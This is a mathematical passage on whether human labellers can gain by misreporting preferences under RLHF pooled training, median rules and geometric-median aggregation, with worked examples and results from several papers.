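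$$U_i(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_q\Big[\langle\theta_i^*,x_q\rangle\big(\sigma(\langle\theta,x_q\rangle)-\tfrac12\big)\Big] = \langle\theta_i^*,\psi(\theta)\rangle, \qquad \psi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_q\Big[\big(\sigma(\langle\theta,x_q\rangle)-\tfrac12\big)x_q\Big].$$

The vector $\psi(\theta)$ is the system's impact. Each entry is the extra amount of one feature that people get, compared with choosing answers by coin toss. Suppose the answers differ by one unit of directness in half the queries and by one unit of caution in the other half. A system with $\theta$ = (2, −1) then has an impact of about (0.19, −0.12), and a labeller with weights (1, 1) gets 0.19 − 0.12 = 0.07 more from it than from coin tosses.

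There may be far more queries than features, so *d* weights cannot set the probability on every query separately. But Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single parameter vector can produce any impact that setting each probability separately could, although impacts at the edge of the achievable range need an infinitely long vector. Unlike with the coordinate-wise median, the achievable impacts don't have to fill a box.

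### Pooled training and the random labeller

Let $p_q$ be the share of the labels on query *q* that favour the first answer. Pooled training minimises the same logistic loss as the fit for a single labeller, so the slope of its loss $\ell$ has the form given earlier, with $p_q$ in place of a single mark:

$$\nabla\ell(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\big(p_q-\sigma(\langle\theta,x_q\rangle)\big)x_q\Big].$$

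At the best fit $\hat\theta$ the slope is zero, so $\sigma(\langle\hat\theta,x_q\rangle)x_q$ and $p_qx_q$ have the same average over queries. Subtracting half the average of $x_q$ from both gives Proposition 4:

$$\psi(\hat\theta) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[(p_q-\tfrac12)\,x_q\big].$$

The right-hand side is the impact of a system that answers each query by copying one of its labels at random. Every labeller therefore gets the same utility from the trained model as from that system. (The Borda count result came from the same condition, with a free score for each answer in place of features.)

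The two systems can still answer individual queries differently. Suppose there is one feature, half the labellers give it a weight of 3 and the other half a weight of −0.5, and the two answers differ by one unit of the feature in half the queries and by two units in the rest. Copying a random label gives the answer with more of the feature in 66.5% of one-unit queries and 63.3% of two-unit queries. The trained model gives it in 58.8% and 67.2%. These rates exceed 50% by 16.5 and 13.3 points for random copying, and by 8.8 and 17.2 points for the trained model. If two-unit queries count double because their answers differ by twice as much, the total is about 43 for each system, so everyone is equally well off under either.

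### Noiseless labels

If every labeller always marks the answer she prefers, her labels show only which answer she votes for on each query, +1 for the first or −1 for the second. Wojtowicz and colleagues call a rule voting-by-issues if it settles each query using only these votes, never makes an answer less likely because a labeller votes for it, and selects any answer that every labeller votes for. If two of three labellers prefer the first answer, a majority rule always selects it, while a rule that averages the votes selects it two-thirds of the time.

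Every voting-by-issues rule is strategyproof (their Theorem 2). A labeller's utility is an average over queries, and her vote on one query does not affect the answers to the others. On each query, voting for the answer she prefers can only make that answer more likely, so one honest report is best for all the queries.

Averaging the votes has the same expected impact as a random dictatorship, which picks one labeller at random and answers every query as she would. The designer must fix each labeller's probability of being picked before seeing any reports. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single trained model can reproduce the lottery's expected utilities, so the developer doesn't have to hold one.

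Their Corollary 1 follows directly. With noiseless labels, $p_q$ is the share of labellers who prefer the first answer, so pooled training is a voting-by-issues rule and is strategyproof. If everyone supplies an equal share of the labels on every query, the rule is the random dictatorship that selects each labeller with probability 1/*k*.

Real labels contain noise. In a dataset of choices between kidney patients, which Wojtowicz and colleagues use in their experiments, people who saw the same comparison again changed their answer 6.9% of the time. Corollary 4 bounds how far noise moves pooled training from the random dictatorship. Multiply every labeller's parameter by a precision $\eta$, let *A* be the average length of $x_q$, and let $m_i$ be the smallest reward difference that labeller *i* perceives in any query. With equal shares,

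$$\Big\|\psi(\hat\theta_\eta)-\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k\psi_i^*\Big\| \;\le\; \frac Ak\sum_{i=1}^k e^{-\eta m_i},$$

where $\psi_i^*$ is the impact labeller *i* would choose. The proof compares the two systems one query at a time. At a reward difference of *u*, a labeller with precision $\eta$ marks the worse answer with probability $\sigma(-\eta u)$, which is at most $e^{-\eta u}$.

If each labeller's smallest reward difference on any query is 1, the bound is 0.37*A* at $\eta$ = 1 and 0.007*A* at $\eta$ = 5. If the smallest difference is 0.01, $\eta$ must be 500 for the bound to reach 0.007*A*. One nearly tied query can therefore make the bound useless, even though the labeller has almost nothing at stake on that query. Calculating the labeller's gain directly avoids this problem.

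### The exact gain with noisy labels

Suppose *k* labellers each judge *n* pairs, and the queries in use are those *kn* pairs, all equally common. Let $y_{i,j}$ be 1 if labeller *i* marks the first answer in her *j*-th pair and 0 otherwise. Proposition 4 then becomes a sum over individual labels,

$$\psi(\hat\theta) = \frac{1}{kn}\sum_{i=1}^k\sum_{j=1}^n\big(y_{i,j}-\tfrac12\big)x_{i,j}.$$

If a labeller's rewards for the two answers in a pair she judges differ by *u*, marking the one she prefers instead of the other adds *u*/(*kn*) to her utility. This amount doesn't depend on her other labels or on anyone else's, so her best strategy is to mark the answer she prefers in every pair, whatever the others do.

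An honest labeller already marks the better answer most of the time. She marks the worse one with probability $1/(1+e^u)$, so correcting all her mistakes gains her on average

$$\frac1k\cdot\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\frac{u_{i,j}}{1+e^{u_{i,j}}},$$

where $u_{i,j}$ is the size of the reward difference in her *j*-th pair. This is exactly what she gains if she chooses her marks directly. Under the *ex ante* definition, where she must choose a parameter, she can get as close to it as she likes by scaling her true parameter up. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that her utility always rises with the scale, so she has no best report.

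The function $u/(1+e^u)$ is largest where $e^u(u-1)=1$, at *u* ≈ 1.28, and its value there is *u* − 1 ≈ 0.28. Rotated by 180°, its graph is part of the curve of an activation function for neural networks. *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives the same two figures, with minus signs, for that curve's lowest point.

| Reward difference *u* | Honest labeller marks the better answer | $u/(1+e^u)$ |
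|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.09 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.27 |
| 1.28 | 78% | 0.28 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.14 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.03 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 0.0005 |

As *u* grows, mistakes do more harm but become rarer. The gain is therefore at most about 0.28/*k*, or 0.0028 for 100 labellers. This bound doesn't depend on *d*, *n* or how well the pairs cover the features. By contrast, in the earlier example with ten features and 1,000 comparisons per labeller, a decisive member of a group of 101 could gain about 0.6 under the repaired median algorithm. The bound is proportional to a labeller's share of the labels, so someone who supplies 10% of them can gain at most about 0.028, however many other labellers there are.

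The figure of 0.28 relies on Bradley-Terry noise, under which mistakes become rare as the stakes rise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that annotators' inconsistency in two datasets was systematic and biased in one direction. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts. If a labeller often marks the wrong answer when much is at stake, she can gain more by correcting herself. Her gain still cannot exceed 2*BL*/*k*, because no reward difference is larger than 2*BL*.

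### When everyone corrects their labels

A labeller in this model gains only by removing her own mistakes, not by marking the answer she likes less. A developer might welcome these corrections, but every labeller has the same incentive, and together their corrections can change the system a great deal.

If everyone agrees and every reward difference is 1, honest labels produce a system that gives the better answer 73% of the time, achieving 46% of the possible improvement over choosing at random. If everyone instead always marks the better answer, the system always gives it, which maximizes welfare.

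The effect is the opposite in the earlier example of allergy warnings, where 70% of labellers give warnings a weight of −0.1 and 30% give them a weight of 1. Suppose every query offers two recipes that differ by one unit of warnings. With honest labels, the system chooses the recipe with more warnings 55% of the time, and average welfare is 0.012 above that of coin tosses. If all labellers remove their mistakes, the system chooses that recipe only 30% of the time, and welfare is 0.046 below that of coin tosses. Welfare falls because the labels no longer reflect how little the majority cares about warnings. In a group of 100, a labeller who mildly dislikes warnings gains only 0.0005 if she alone corrects her labels.

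### Why the impossibility theorem still holds

Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that a strategyproof rule may achieve only 1/*k* of the best welfare if labellers can rank the answers in any order. Pooled training with noisy labels isn't strategyproof, so their theorem doesn't apply here. With noiseless labels and equal shares, pooled training is a random dictatorship, one of the mixtures that Gibbard's theorem allows. In the earlier example where everyone has the same second choice, its welfare is close to the 1/*k* limit.

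Other voting-by-issues rules, such as a majority vote on each query, can avoid dictatorship because the model restricts both the options and the preferences. Each query has only two answers, and a majority vote between two options is strategyproof. Utilities also add up across queries. A labeller who wanted the system to take the same position on two related queries, whichever position it was, might gain by voting against her preference on one of them. Linear rewards rule out this preference. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that the classical results single out random dictatorship only when people's preferences can vary more widely.

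A chatbot can usually give far more than two answers to a prompt. Picking a labeller at random and giving her favourite answer is still strategyproof in that case, but voting-by-issues and the calculation of the gain both rely on choices between two answers.

### When the conditions fail

The exact formula also requires the same queries, in the same proportions, in training and in use. Suppose there is one feature, training pairs differ by one unit, queries in use differ by two, and the other labellers are evenly split. Each of labeller 1's marks then moves the system's choices twice as far as it moves the label shares, and each choice is worth twice as much to her. In a large group, her gain can reach about 1.1/*k*, four times the bound. Her gain still shrinks as the group grows, but no single rate holds for every set of queries.

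The best fit must also be finite. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) gives the classical condition that the labels must overlap, meaning that every possible parameter agrees with at least one label and contradicts at least one other. Adding labels cannot remove an overlap, so if the other labellers' data already overlap, labeller 1 cannot make the fit infinite. Candès and Sur show that when features are random and labels are coin tosses, large datasets with more than two comparisons per feature almost always overlap. More consistent labels require more comparisons. Without overlap, Proposition 4 holds only in the limit of endless training, and the result in practice depends on when the developer stops training.

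Many developers add a penalty $\frac\rho2\|\theta\|^2$ to keep the parameter short. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculate that this changes the impact by $-\rho\hat\theta$. A labeller can then gain by marking the answer she considers worse, because the penalty weakens the system's response to some features more than others. Suppose half the queries have $x_q$ = (2, 1) and half have (2, −1), the labels are nearly balanced and $\rho$ = 0.25. The penalty cuts a label's effect on the first feature by 20% and on the second by 50%. A labeller with weights (1, −2.5) values the first kind of query at 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, so she prefers the second answer. But marking the first answer raises her utility, in proportion to 0.8 × 2 − 0.5 × 2.5 = 0.35.

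### Giving the top-scoring answer instead of sampling

The 1/*k* limit no longer holds if the system always gives the answer with the higher score. Suppose 101 labellers judge one query many times, labeller 1 prefers answer A by 1, and the other 100 mark A in 49.75% of their comparisons. If labeller 1 is honest, A's overall share is 49.98%, so the system always gives B. If she marks A every time, the share rises to 50.25%, so the system always gives A, and she gains 1. If the system sampled its answers, the same lie would gain her 0.0027. A larger group could be just as close to a tie, so her largest possible gain doesn't shrink as more labellers join.

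Standard RLHF is somewhere between these two cases. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that if 51% of people prefer one answer, maximising reward alone makes the system give it every time. With the usual penalty for moving away from the initial model, the best policy gives answer *y* with probability proportional to

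$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the initial model and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. For two answers, this matches the labellers' choices in general only if $\beta$ = 1 and the initial model gives both answers equally often. With a neutral initial model, a 51% preference becomes 60% at $\beta$ = 0.1 and 98% at $\beta$ = 0.01.

For a single query with a neutral initial model and $\beta$ of at most 1, a small change in the labels moves the system's choice by up to 1/$\beta$ times as much as under sampling, so the bound on the gain becomes 0.28/($\beta k$). With $k$ = 100 labellers and $\beta$ = 0.01, the bound is 0.28, the same as for a lone labeller under sampling.

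A biased initial model can weaken or strengthen a labeller's influence. Suppose the initial model gives one of two answers 99% of the time and $\beta$ = 1. If the labels are evenly split, the trained system still gives that answer 99% of the time, and one more label has about 4% of its usual effect. If the labels favour the other answer 99 to 1, the trained system gives each answer half the time, and one more label has about 25 times its usual effect. In experiments with the language models Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, Xiao and colleagues found that the initial model often strongly favoured one of two randomly generated answers, while the reward model's preferences were more even.

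They propose replacing the usual penalty with a bonus for varied answers, so that the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^{r(y)}$. For two answers, this is exactly the sampling that the 0.28/*k* bound requires, although they aimed to keep minority opinions in the output. Applying the bonus to every possible text raised the perplexity of OPT-1.3B, a measure of how unnatural its text is, from about 7 to over 2,300, so they limited the bonus to answers that are reasonably likely under the initial model. On Llama-2-7B, this version reduced the divergence between the system's choices and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57, which still left a large mismatch. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) still describes collapse onto a few high-reward answers as a common result of training for expected reward alone.

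### What random dictatorship costs

A random dictatorship can lose all the welfare that a better rule would achieve. Suppose four of five labellers have weights (−1, 0.1) on directness and caution, and the fifth has (4, 0.1). The weights on directness average to zero, and all five labellers mildly prefer caution. In every query, one answer is one unit more direct than the other. That answer is also one unit more cautious in half the queries and one unit less cautious in the other half.

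Every labeller cares more about directness than caution, so she decides every query by directness alone. The more direct answer is more cautious exactly half the time, so the system is no more cautious than if it chose by coin toss, whichever labeller it follows. Average welfare is no higher either. Always choosing the more cautious answer would have raised average welfare by 0.05. Wojtowicz and colleagues generalise this in their Proposition 3. However the designer sets the probabilities, a random dictatorship achieves an arbitrarily small fraction of the best welfare for some preferences. The fraction can fall below 1/*k* because they measure welfare relative to coin tosses.

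They also calculated the loss using people's actual choices in four datasets. They estimated a reward parameter for each person and treated the recorded queries as the ones the system would face. They then compared a random dictatorship that gives everyone equal probability with the policy that maximises average welfare. The majority margin in the table is the average gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a query, so 0.60 corresponds to a typical split of 80 to 20. The last column shows how often the estimated parameters predicted choices left out of the fit.

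| Dataset | Features | Majority margin | Welfare lost | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 5 | 0.66 | 15.7% | 87.8% |
| Community Alignment (chatbot answers) | 15 | 0.60 | 26.0% | 74.5% |
| 412 Food Rescue (food donations) | 7 | 0.52 | 31.0% | 79.5% |
| Moral Machine (trolley problems) | 20 | 0.41 | 41.8% | 60.1% |

If everyone cared equally, a query with margin *m* would give the best policy a benefit proportional to *m* and the random dictatorship a benefit proportional to $m^2$. The dictatorship therefore loses the largest share of the benefit on close votes, where the group as a whole has the least at stake, so the loss is smaller than the margins might suggest.

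The Moral Machine figure is the least reliable. On choices left out of the fit, the estimated parameters had a log loss of 1.005, worse than the 0.693 from guessing 50–50 every time. Log loss penalises confident mistakes. Errors of this size probably make people look more divided than they are, so the true loss may be below 41.8%. The food donation data come from only 19 people.

Community Alignment is the closest of the four to RLHF. The analysis covers 2,387 annotators who each gave at least 20 responses. If they supplied equal shares of the labels and the other conditions held, none could gain more than about 0.0001 by misreporting. When choices were nearly noiseless, the random dictatorship left some annotators worse off than coin tosses would have, but so did the policy that maximised average welfare.

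The dataset may also overstate how much people disagree about a chatbot's ordinary answers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, built it by asking a model for four answers that represent diverse values. When they instead sampled four answers independently from each of 21 models, 60–80% of the sets contained no answer that expressed traditional values or none that put security first. A random dictatorship would probably lose less welfare when the answers are this similar, but a labeller whose preferred answer never appears gets little from any rule for choosing among the answers that do.

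## The geometric median and gains measured as a ratio

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to everyone's reports. Like the coordinate-wise median, it equals the ordinary median when there is only one feature. A labeller's influence on it shrinks as 1/*k*, the same rate as her gain in pooled training with sampled answers, but her gain under the geometric median can look large if it is measured as a ratio.

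El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, assume that each labeller reports a vector of *d* numbers directly, so there is no estimation error and *n* plays no role. A labeller has a target vector *t* and wants the outcome to be as close to it as possible. If she reports *s* instead, her gain is the ratio

$$\frac{\|\text{outcome when she reports } t\;-\;t\|}{\|\text{outcome when she reports } s\;-\;t\|}.$$

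A rule is $\alpha$-strategyproof if this ratio never exceeds $1+\alpha$, whatever her target, her report and the others' reports. Setting $\alpha$ to zero gives ordinary strategyproofness. The ratio doesn't depend on scale, so cutting the distance from 3 to 2 gives the same ratio as cutting it from 0.003 to 0.002.

### Averages and unit pulls

As in the earlier example of answer lengths, one labeller can move an average anywhere. If she reports *k* times her target minus the sum of the others' reports, the average is exactly her target, so the ratio is infinite.

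To see why the geometric median resists this, imagine that each report pulls on the outcome with a force of one unit, however far away it is. The outcome rests where the pulls cancel. A labeller can change the direction of her pull but not its strength. Even a group of *S* colluding labellers cannot move the outcome arbitrarily far if *T* > *S* others are honest. El-Mhamdi and colleagues adapt a 1989 result to show that the outcome stays within

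$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-S^2/T^2}}\times(\text{distance to the furthest honest report})$$

of the honest labellers' own geometric median, from which they also measure the furthest report. With 40 colluders and 60 honest labellers, the factor is 1.34.

A labeller can still gain by misreporting. In a version of their three-person example, labeller 1 wants (0, 2), labeller 2 reports (0, 0), and labeller 3 reports a point so far to the right that its pull is effectively horizontal. The outcome is the point where the three unit pulls cancel, which requires them to be 120° apart. If labeller 1 reports honestly, the outcome is (0.58, 1), which is 1.15 from her target. If she reports (0, 3), the outcome is (0.87, 1.5), which is 1 from her target. Her gain, measured as the ratio of the honest distance to the misreported one, is $2/\sqrt3$, or about 1.15.

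### The outcomes one labeller can reach

Let *V* = *k* − 1 be the number of other labellers, and $\mathcal L(z)$ the average distance from *z* to their reports. The gradient $\nabla\mathcal L(z)$ is their average pull with its sign reversed. The outcome can rest at *z* only if labeller 1's pull, of strength at most 1, cancels *V* times that average. The set of outcomes she can reach is therefore

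$$\mathcal A_V=\{z:\ \|\nabla\mathcal L(z)\|\le 1/V\}.$$

(At a point where someone's report lies, the gradient can take a range of values, and one of length 1/*V* or less is enough.)

El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that, unless the others' reports all lie on one line, she can reach any point in this set by reporting it. If her target is in the set, she gets it by reporting honestly. Otherwise, her best report is the reachable point nearest to her target. In the three-person example, she could have reported (0.87, 1.5) itself instead of (0, 3).

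When *V* is large, the reachable set is small and the gradient is nearly linear within it. Let $g_0$ be the others' geometric median and *H* the matrix of second derivatives of $\mathcal L$ there. Then $\nabla\mathcal L(z)\approx H(z-g_0)$, and the reachable set is approximately the ellipsoid $\|H(z-g_0)\|\le 1/V$. Its half-axes are 1/*V* divided by the eigenvalues of *H*, so the ellipsoid shrinks in proportion to 1/*V* without changing shape.

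The shape of the set of outcomes one labeller can reach depends on how the other labellers' reports are spread out. Moving the outcome directly towards a report doesn't change the direction of that report's pull, but moving it sideways does. If most reports are far to the left or far to the right, a small horizontal move hardly changes the balance of pulls, so one labeller can shift the outcome relatively far in that direction. A vertical move turns every pull to oppose it, so she can't shift the outcome as far vertically, and the reachable set is long and flat.

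### No finite bound for all reports

Theorem 1 of El-Mhamdi and colleagues states that the geometric median is not $\alpha$-strategyproof for any finite $\alpha$. Their proof puts a quarter of the other labellers at each of the four points (±*X*, ±1). The geometric median is (0, 0), and

$$H=(1+X^2)^{-3/2}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&X^2\end{pmatrix}.$$

(They print an extra factor of 1/4, which doesn't affect the shape.) With *X* = 10, the reachable set is 100 times as long as it is wide.

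Suppose labeller 1's target is just outside the set. If she is honest, the outcome rests at a boundary point *g* where her pull, in some direction *x*, cancels the others' pulls. But the direction perpendicular to the boundary at *g* is *Hx*. Unless *x* and *Hx* point the same way, *g* is not the nearest reachable point to her target. Close to the boundary, the best misreport multiplies her distance by the cosine of the angle between *x* and *Hx*, so her gain is

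$$\frac{\|x\|\,\|Hx\|}{x^\top Hx}.$$

The worst direction is *x* = (*X*, 1), for which *Hx* is proportional to (1, *X*) and the gain is $(1+X^2)/(2X)$. The gain is 5.05 for *X* = 10 and grows without limit as *X* increases. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove a lower bound a quarter as large, which is enough to prove the theorem.

The table, which is not from their paper, applies the ellipsoid approximation to *X* = 10.

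| Other labellers | Half-length of reachable set | Half-width | Largest cut in distance | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.0010 | 0.025 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 0.010 | 0.00010 | 0.0025 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0010 | 0.000010 | 0.00025 | 5 |

Every column except the last shrinks as 1/*V*. The last two columns also describe different labellers. The largest cut in distance goes to a labeller whose target is far away, and whose ratio is close to 1. The largest ratio occurs only when the target almost touches the reachable set. In the proof, an honest report puts the outcome $V^{-3/2}$ from the target, which is one millionth when there are 10,000 other labellers. A fivefold gain then moves the outcome 0.8 millionths closer.

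El-Mhamdi and colleagues expect strong incentives to be rare in practice, because large ratios require very precisely placed targets. They also warn of a possible vicious cycle, though they do not prove that it happens. A labeller's best misreport is closer than their true target to the line along which the others disagree most. If everyone misreports this way, the reports become even flatter, which strengthens the incentive, until the vote depends only on the most polarised feature.

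### A bound for typical reports

Because no bound holds for all reports, El-Mhamdi and colleagues look for one that holds for most. They assume the other labellers' reports are independent draws from a fixed distribution. A rule is asymptotically $\alpha$-strategyproof if, for any margin $\varepsilon > 0$ and failure probability $\delta > 0$, the ratio in every large enough group is at most $1+\alpha+\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. When the bound holds, it covers every target and every misreport at once, so it still applies if labeller 1 has seen everyone else's report.

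Their main result, Theorem 2, is that the geometric median is asymptotically $\alpha$-strategyproof with

$$\alpha=\text{skew}(H_\infty)=\max_{x\neq0}\frac{\|x\|\,\|H_\infty x\|}{x^\top H_\infty x}-1,$$

where $H_\infty$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the expected distance to a random report, taken at the distribution's geometric median. If $\Lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of $H_\infty$ divided by the smallest, they prove that

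$$\frac{1+\Lambda}{2\sqrt\Lambda}-1\;\le\;\alpha\;\le\;\Lambda-1,$$

with equality on the left in two dimensions. A classical inequality due to Leonid Kantorovich gives equality on the left in every dimension. For $\Lambda$ = 100, $\alpha$ is therefore 4.05, far below the upper bound of 99.

The number of features does not appear in the formula. What matters is how evenly disagreement is spread across them. Suppose there are ten features and all reports are about equally far from the geometric median. If each feature accounts for a tenth of the squared distance, $\alpha$ is 0. If one feature accounts for half and the others share the rest equally, $\alpha$ is about 0.05. At 90% it is 0.73, and at 99% it is 4.0. (These figures are also not from the paper.)

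### Why a large group behaves like its distribution

The proof has to show that the reachable set for *V* actual reports is close to the one predicted from the distribution. At any fixed point, $\nabla\mathcal L$ is an average of *V* independent unit vectors, so each of its entries differs from its expected value by more than $\tau$ with probability at most $2e^{-V\tau^2/2}$. El-Mhamdi and colleagues apply this inequality at 2*d* points, one on each side of the distribution's geometric median along each of *d* perpendicular axes. With high probability, the pull $-\nabla\mathcal L$ at every one of these points is close to its expected value, which points inwards. Since $\mathcal L$ is convex, the actual geometric median then lies within $V^{-r}$ of the distribution's, for any *r* below 1/2 once *V* is large enough.

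The second derivatives are also averages, so they approach $H_\infty$. But the distance to a report isn't differentiable at the report itself, and a report very close to the geometric median would make the higher derivatives very large. This is unlikely when the dimension $d$ is high. The chance that a report falls within a small distance $\rho$ of a given point is roughly proportional to $\rho^d$, so if $r_1 > 1/d$, probably none of the $V$ reports is within $V^{-r_1}$ of that point.

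The last step uses the third derivatives to show that the reachable set is convex. The whole set then lies on one side of the flat surface that touches it at the honest outcome, so no misreport can bring the outcome closer to the target than that surface is.

To fit these estimates together, the proof needs exponents with

$$\frac2d<2r_1<r_3<r_2<\frac12,$$

which exist only if *d* is at least 5. The same condition keeps the variance of the third derivatives finite. It may be a product of the method. With two features, the nearest of *V* reports is typically about $1/\sqrt V$ from the geometric median, well outside a reachable set of size 1/*V*. Language models easily meet the condition. A more practical limitation is that the theorem doesn't give a usable figure for how large the group must be.

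### A simulation with two features

El-Mhamdi and colleagues tested the effect of polarisation by drawing 500,000 reports from a two-dimensional normal distribution with variances *c* and 1/*c*. They added 5,000 strategic voters, about 1% of the total, gave them a common target that they expected to be vulnerable, and searched a grid for the best misreport. The gain rose with *c*. The plot in the published version of *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* covers values of *c* up to about 40, and its $\alpha$ axis is labelled only up to 0.15.

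These gains are small given that, at *c* = 40, the reports are spread 40 times as widely along one feature as along the other. But for a normal distribution, $\Lambda$ is only about $\ln(4c)-1$ when *c* is large, by a calculation not in the paper. That gives $\Lambda$ ≈ 4.1 and a limit for $\alpha$ of about 0.26. Reports near the centre, which the four-point example lacks, pull in many different directions and keep the reachable set from becoming very flat. The search may also have missed the combination of target and misreport that gains the most, which El-Mhamdi and colleagues note is a general problem with such tests.

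### Rescaling the features

Labellers may care about some features more than others. El-Mhamdi and colleagues represent this with a matrix *S*, so that a labeller wants to minimise $\|S(z-t)\|$. The limit on her gain then depends on the skew of $S^{-1}H_\infty S^{-1}$. In the four-point example with *X* = 10, if she cares twice as much about the polarised first feature, the largest ratio rises from 5 to 10. If she instead cares ten times as much about the second feature, the ratio falls to 1.

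This suggests weakening everyone's pull along the polarised features. The skewed geometric median multiplies all reports by a matrix $\Sigma$, finds the geometric median, and then reverses the multiplication. Let $H^\Sigma$ be the matrix of second derivatives for the rescaled distance. Theorem 3 gives a limit of

$$\alpha=\text{skew}\big(S^{-1}H^\Sigma S^{-1}\big),$$

which is zero when $H^\Sigma$ is proportional to $S^2$. (The theorem prints $S^{1/2}$, which conflicts with its own formula and with the corollary that follows from it.) Since $H^\Sigma$ cannot be proportional to two different matrices unless they are proportional to each other, no rescaling removes the gain for two labellers with different priorities.

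El-Mhamdi and colleagues leave open whether a suitable $\Sigma$ always exists, even for one set of priorities. The four-point example suggests that it doesn't. Shrinking the first feature by a factor of 10 moves the points to the corners of a square and makes the reachable set a disc. Undoing the shrinkage stretches the disc into an ellipse, and the largest ratio for a labeller who cares equally about both features is still 5.05. No other $\Sigma$ lowers this ratio, because in two dimensions rescaling only changes each report's weight in $H^\Sigma$, and here all the reports are lopsided in the same way.

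Rescaling can lower the largest ratio when labellers disagree about different features. If half the reports are split between (10, 0) and (−10, 0), and the other half between (0, 1) and (0, −1), the largest ratio is 1.74, and shrinking the first feature to 46% of its size reduces it to 1.

### What each median assumes about preferences

The coordinate-wise median is exactly strategyproof for labellers who want the outcome close to a target. Squared distance is a sum with one term per feature, and as in Moulin's one-dimensional case, a labeller can only move each median away from her target by misreporting. The box assumption holds because the outcome can be any vector. The result also holds if labellers weight the features differently.

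A labeller can gain by misreporting when her preferences link the features. Suppose labeller 1's target is (1, 1), but she cares mainly that the two features are equal. If the others report (0, 0) and (0, 1), an honest report gives (0, 1). Reporting (1, 0) instead gives (0, 0), which she prefers because its features are equal.

Even if every labeller cares only about ordinary distance, so that preferences vary much less, few additional rules become strategyproof, as Jia (2026) shows in *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces*. He considers rules that ignore who gave which report, follow unanimous reports, shift with the reports if all of them shift together, and don't let one person move the outcome arbitrarily far. Such a rule is strategyproof only if it picks a fixed rank, such as the median or the second-lowest value, along each of a set of perpendicular axes. With at least three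 labellers, the geometric median meets the four conditions but doesn't work this way, so it isn't strategyproof. *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (2020) lists earlier results for two dimensions. One of them shows that if the number of people is odd and the rule must also be Pareto optimal, it must be the coordinate-wise median for some choice of axes.

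Strategyproofness requires giving up some closeness to the reports. *Approximation guarantees of Median Mechanism in $\mathbb{R}^d$* (Gravin and Jia, 2025) proves that the total distance from the coordinate-wise median to the reports is at most $\sqrt{6\sqrt3-8}$, or about 1.55, times the total from the geometric median, which is by definition the smallest possible. The previous bound was $\sqrt d$, or 10 for a hundred features. Jia proves that with three or more people, no strategyproof rule that ignores identities has a better worst-case ratio.

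The coordinate-wise median also depends on the choice of axes. For reports of (0, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 1) it is (1, 1), but turning the axes by 45° moves it to (1.5, 1.5) in the original coordinates. It can also fall outside the convex hull of the reports. If three people each want to spend the whole budget on a different item, the coordinate-wise median is zero for every item, while the geometric median is a third of the budget for each.

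Labellers who care about the policy, as in the model of Kleine Buening and colleagues, do not always benefit from an estimate closer to their own parameter. Suppose the system takes the geometric median of the reported parameters and then chooses the best policy in the box $[-1,1]^2$, which depends only on the signs of the two weights. Let the parameters of 10,000 other labellers form the four-point pattern around (1, −0.0005) with *X* = 10, and let labeller 1's true parameter be (11, 1).

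| Labeller 1's report | Geometric median | System's features | Her utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| (11, 1), honest | (1.10, −0.0004) | (1, −1) | 10 |
| (1, 1) | (1.00, 0.0005) | (1, 1) | 12 |

The labeller's misreport moves the geometric median further from her true parameter, so it is a loss when measured by the ratio. But the misreport changes the sign of the second weight and raises her utility by 2.

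## Bounds from uniform convergence and from limits on each person's influence

The bound on the gain under the median algorithm depends on how well a labeller's marks reveal her reward parameter. Two other arguments bound the gain without estimating anyone's parameter. The first comes from regression, where people report numbers, and relies on a large sample resembling the distribution it was drawn from. The second limits how far one person can move the result.

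### Regression on reported numbers

In strategic regression, each person knows the true values at certain points and wants the fitted function to match them. People have misreported training data for regression in practice. The fashion chain Zara predicted demand partly from its store managers' requests, which managers often inflated when popular items were scarce.

This kind of lie works under least squares because a larger number pulls the fit further. Minimising the total absolute error removes the incentive. Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia (2010) proved in *Incentive compatible regression learning* that this rule is strategyproof, even against groups, if each person cares about a single point and the set of allowed functions is convex.

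A short argument shows why one person cannot gain. Let $F(f)$ be the error of a function *f* on everyone else's labels. Suppose that with honest labels the rule picks *f*, and that its prediction $f(x)$ at her point is above her true value. To gain, she needs a false label that makes the rule pick some *g* with a lower prediction. Since *f* was the best fit to her honest label,

$$F(g)-F(f)\;\ge\; f(x)-g(x).$$

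Since *g* is the best fit to her false label, and an absolute error never changes by more than the prediction does,

$$F(g)-F(f)\;\le\; f(x)-g(x).$$

The two sides must therefore be equal, which means *f* and *g* tie under both labels. A fixed tie-breaking rule that favours smaller functions then picks the same one each time, so her lie does not change the outcome.

*Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* (Chen, Podimata and colleagues, 2018) proved that the argument still works, for groups as well as individuals, if *F* includes a convex penalty or gives people different fixed weights. When the function is a single constant, these penalties reproduce Moulin's phantom voters. However, some methods related to the median stop being strategyproof in higher dimensions. The paper gives an example in which fitting the 40th percentile instead of the median lets someone gain by lying.

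### The price in squared error

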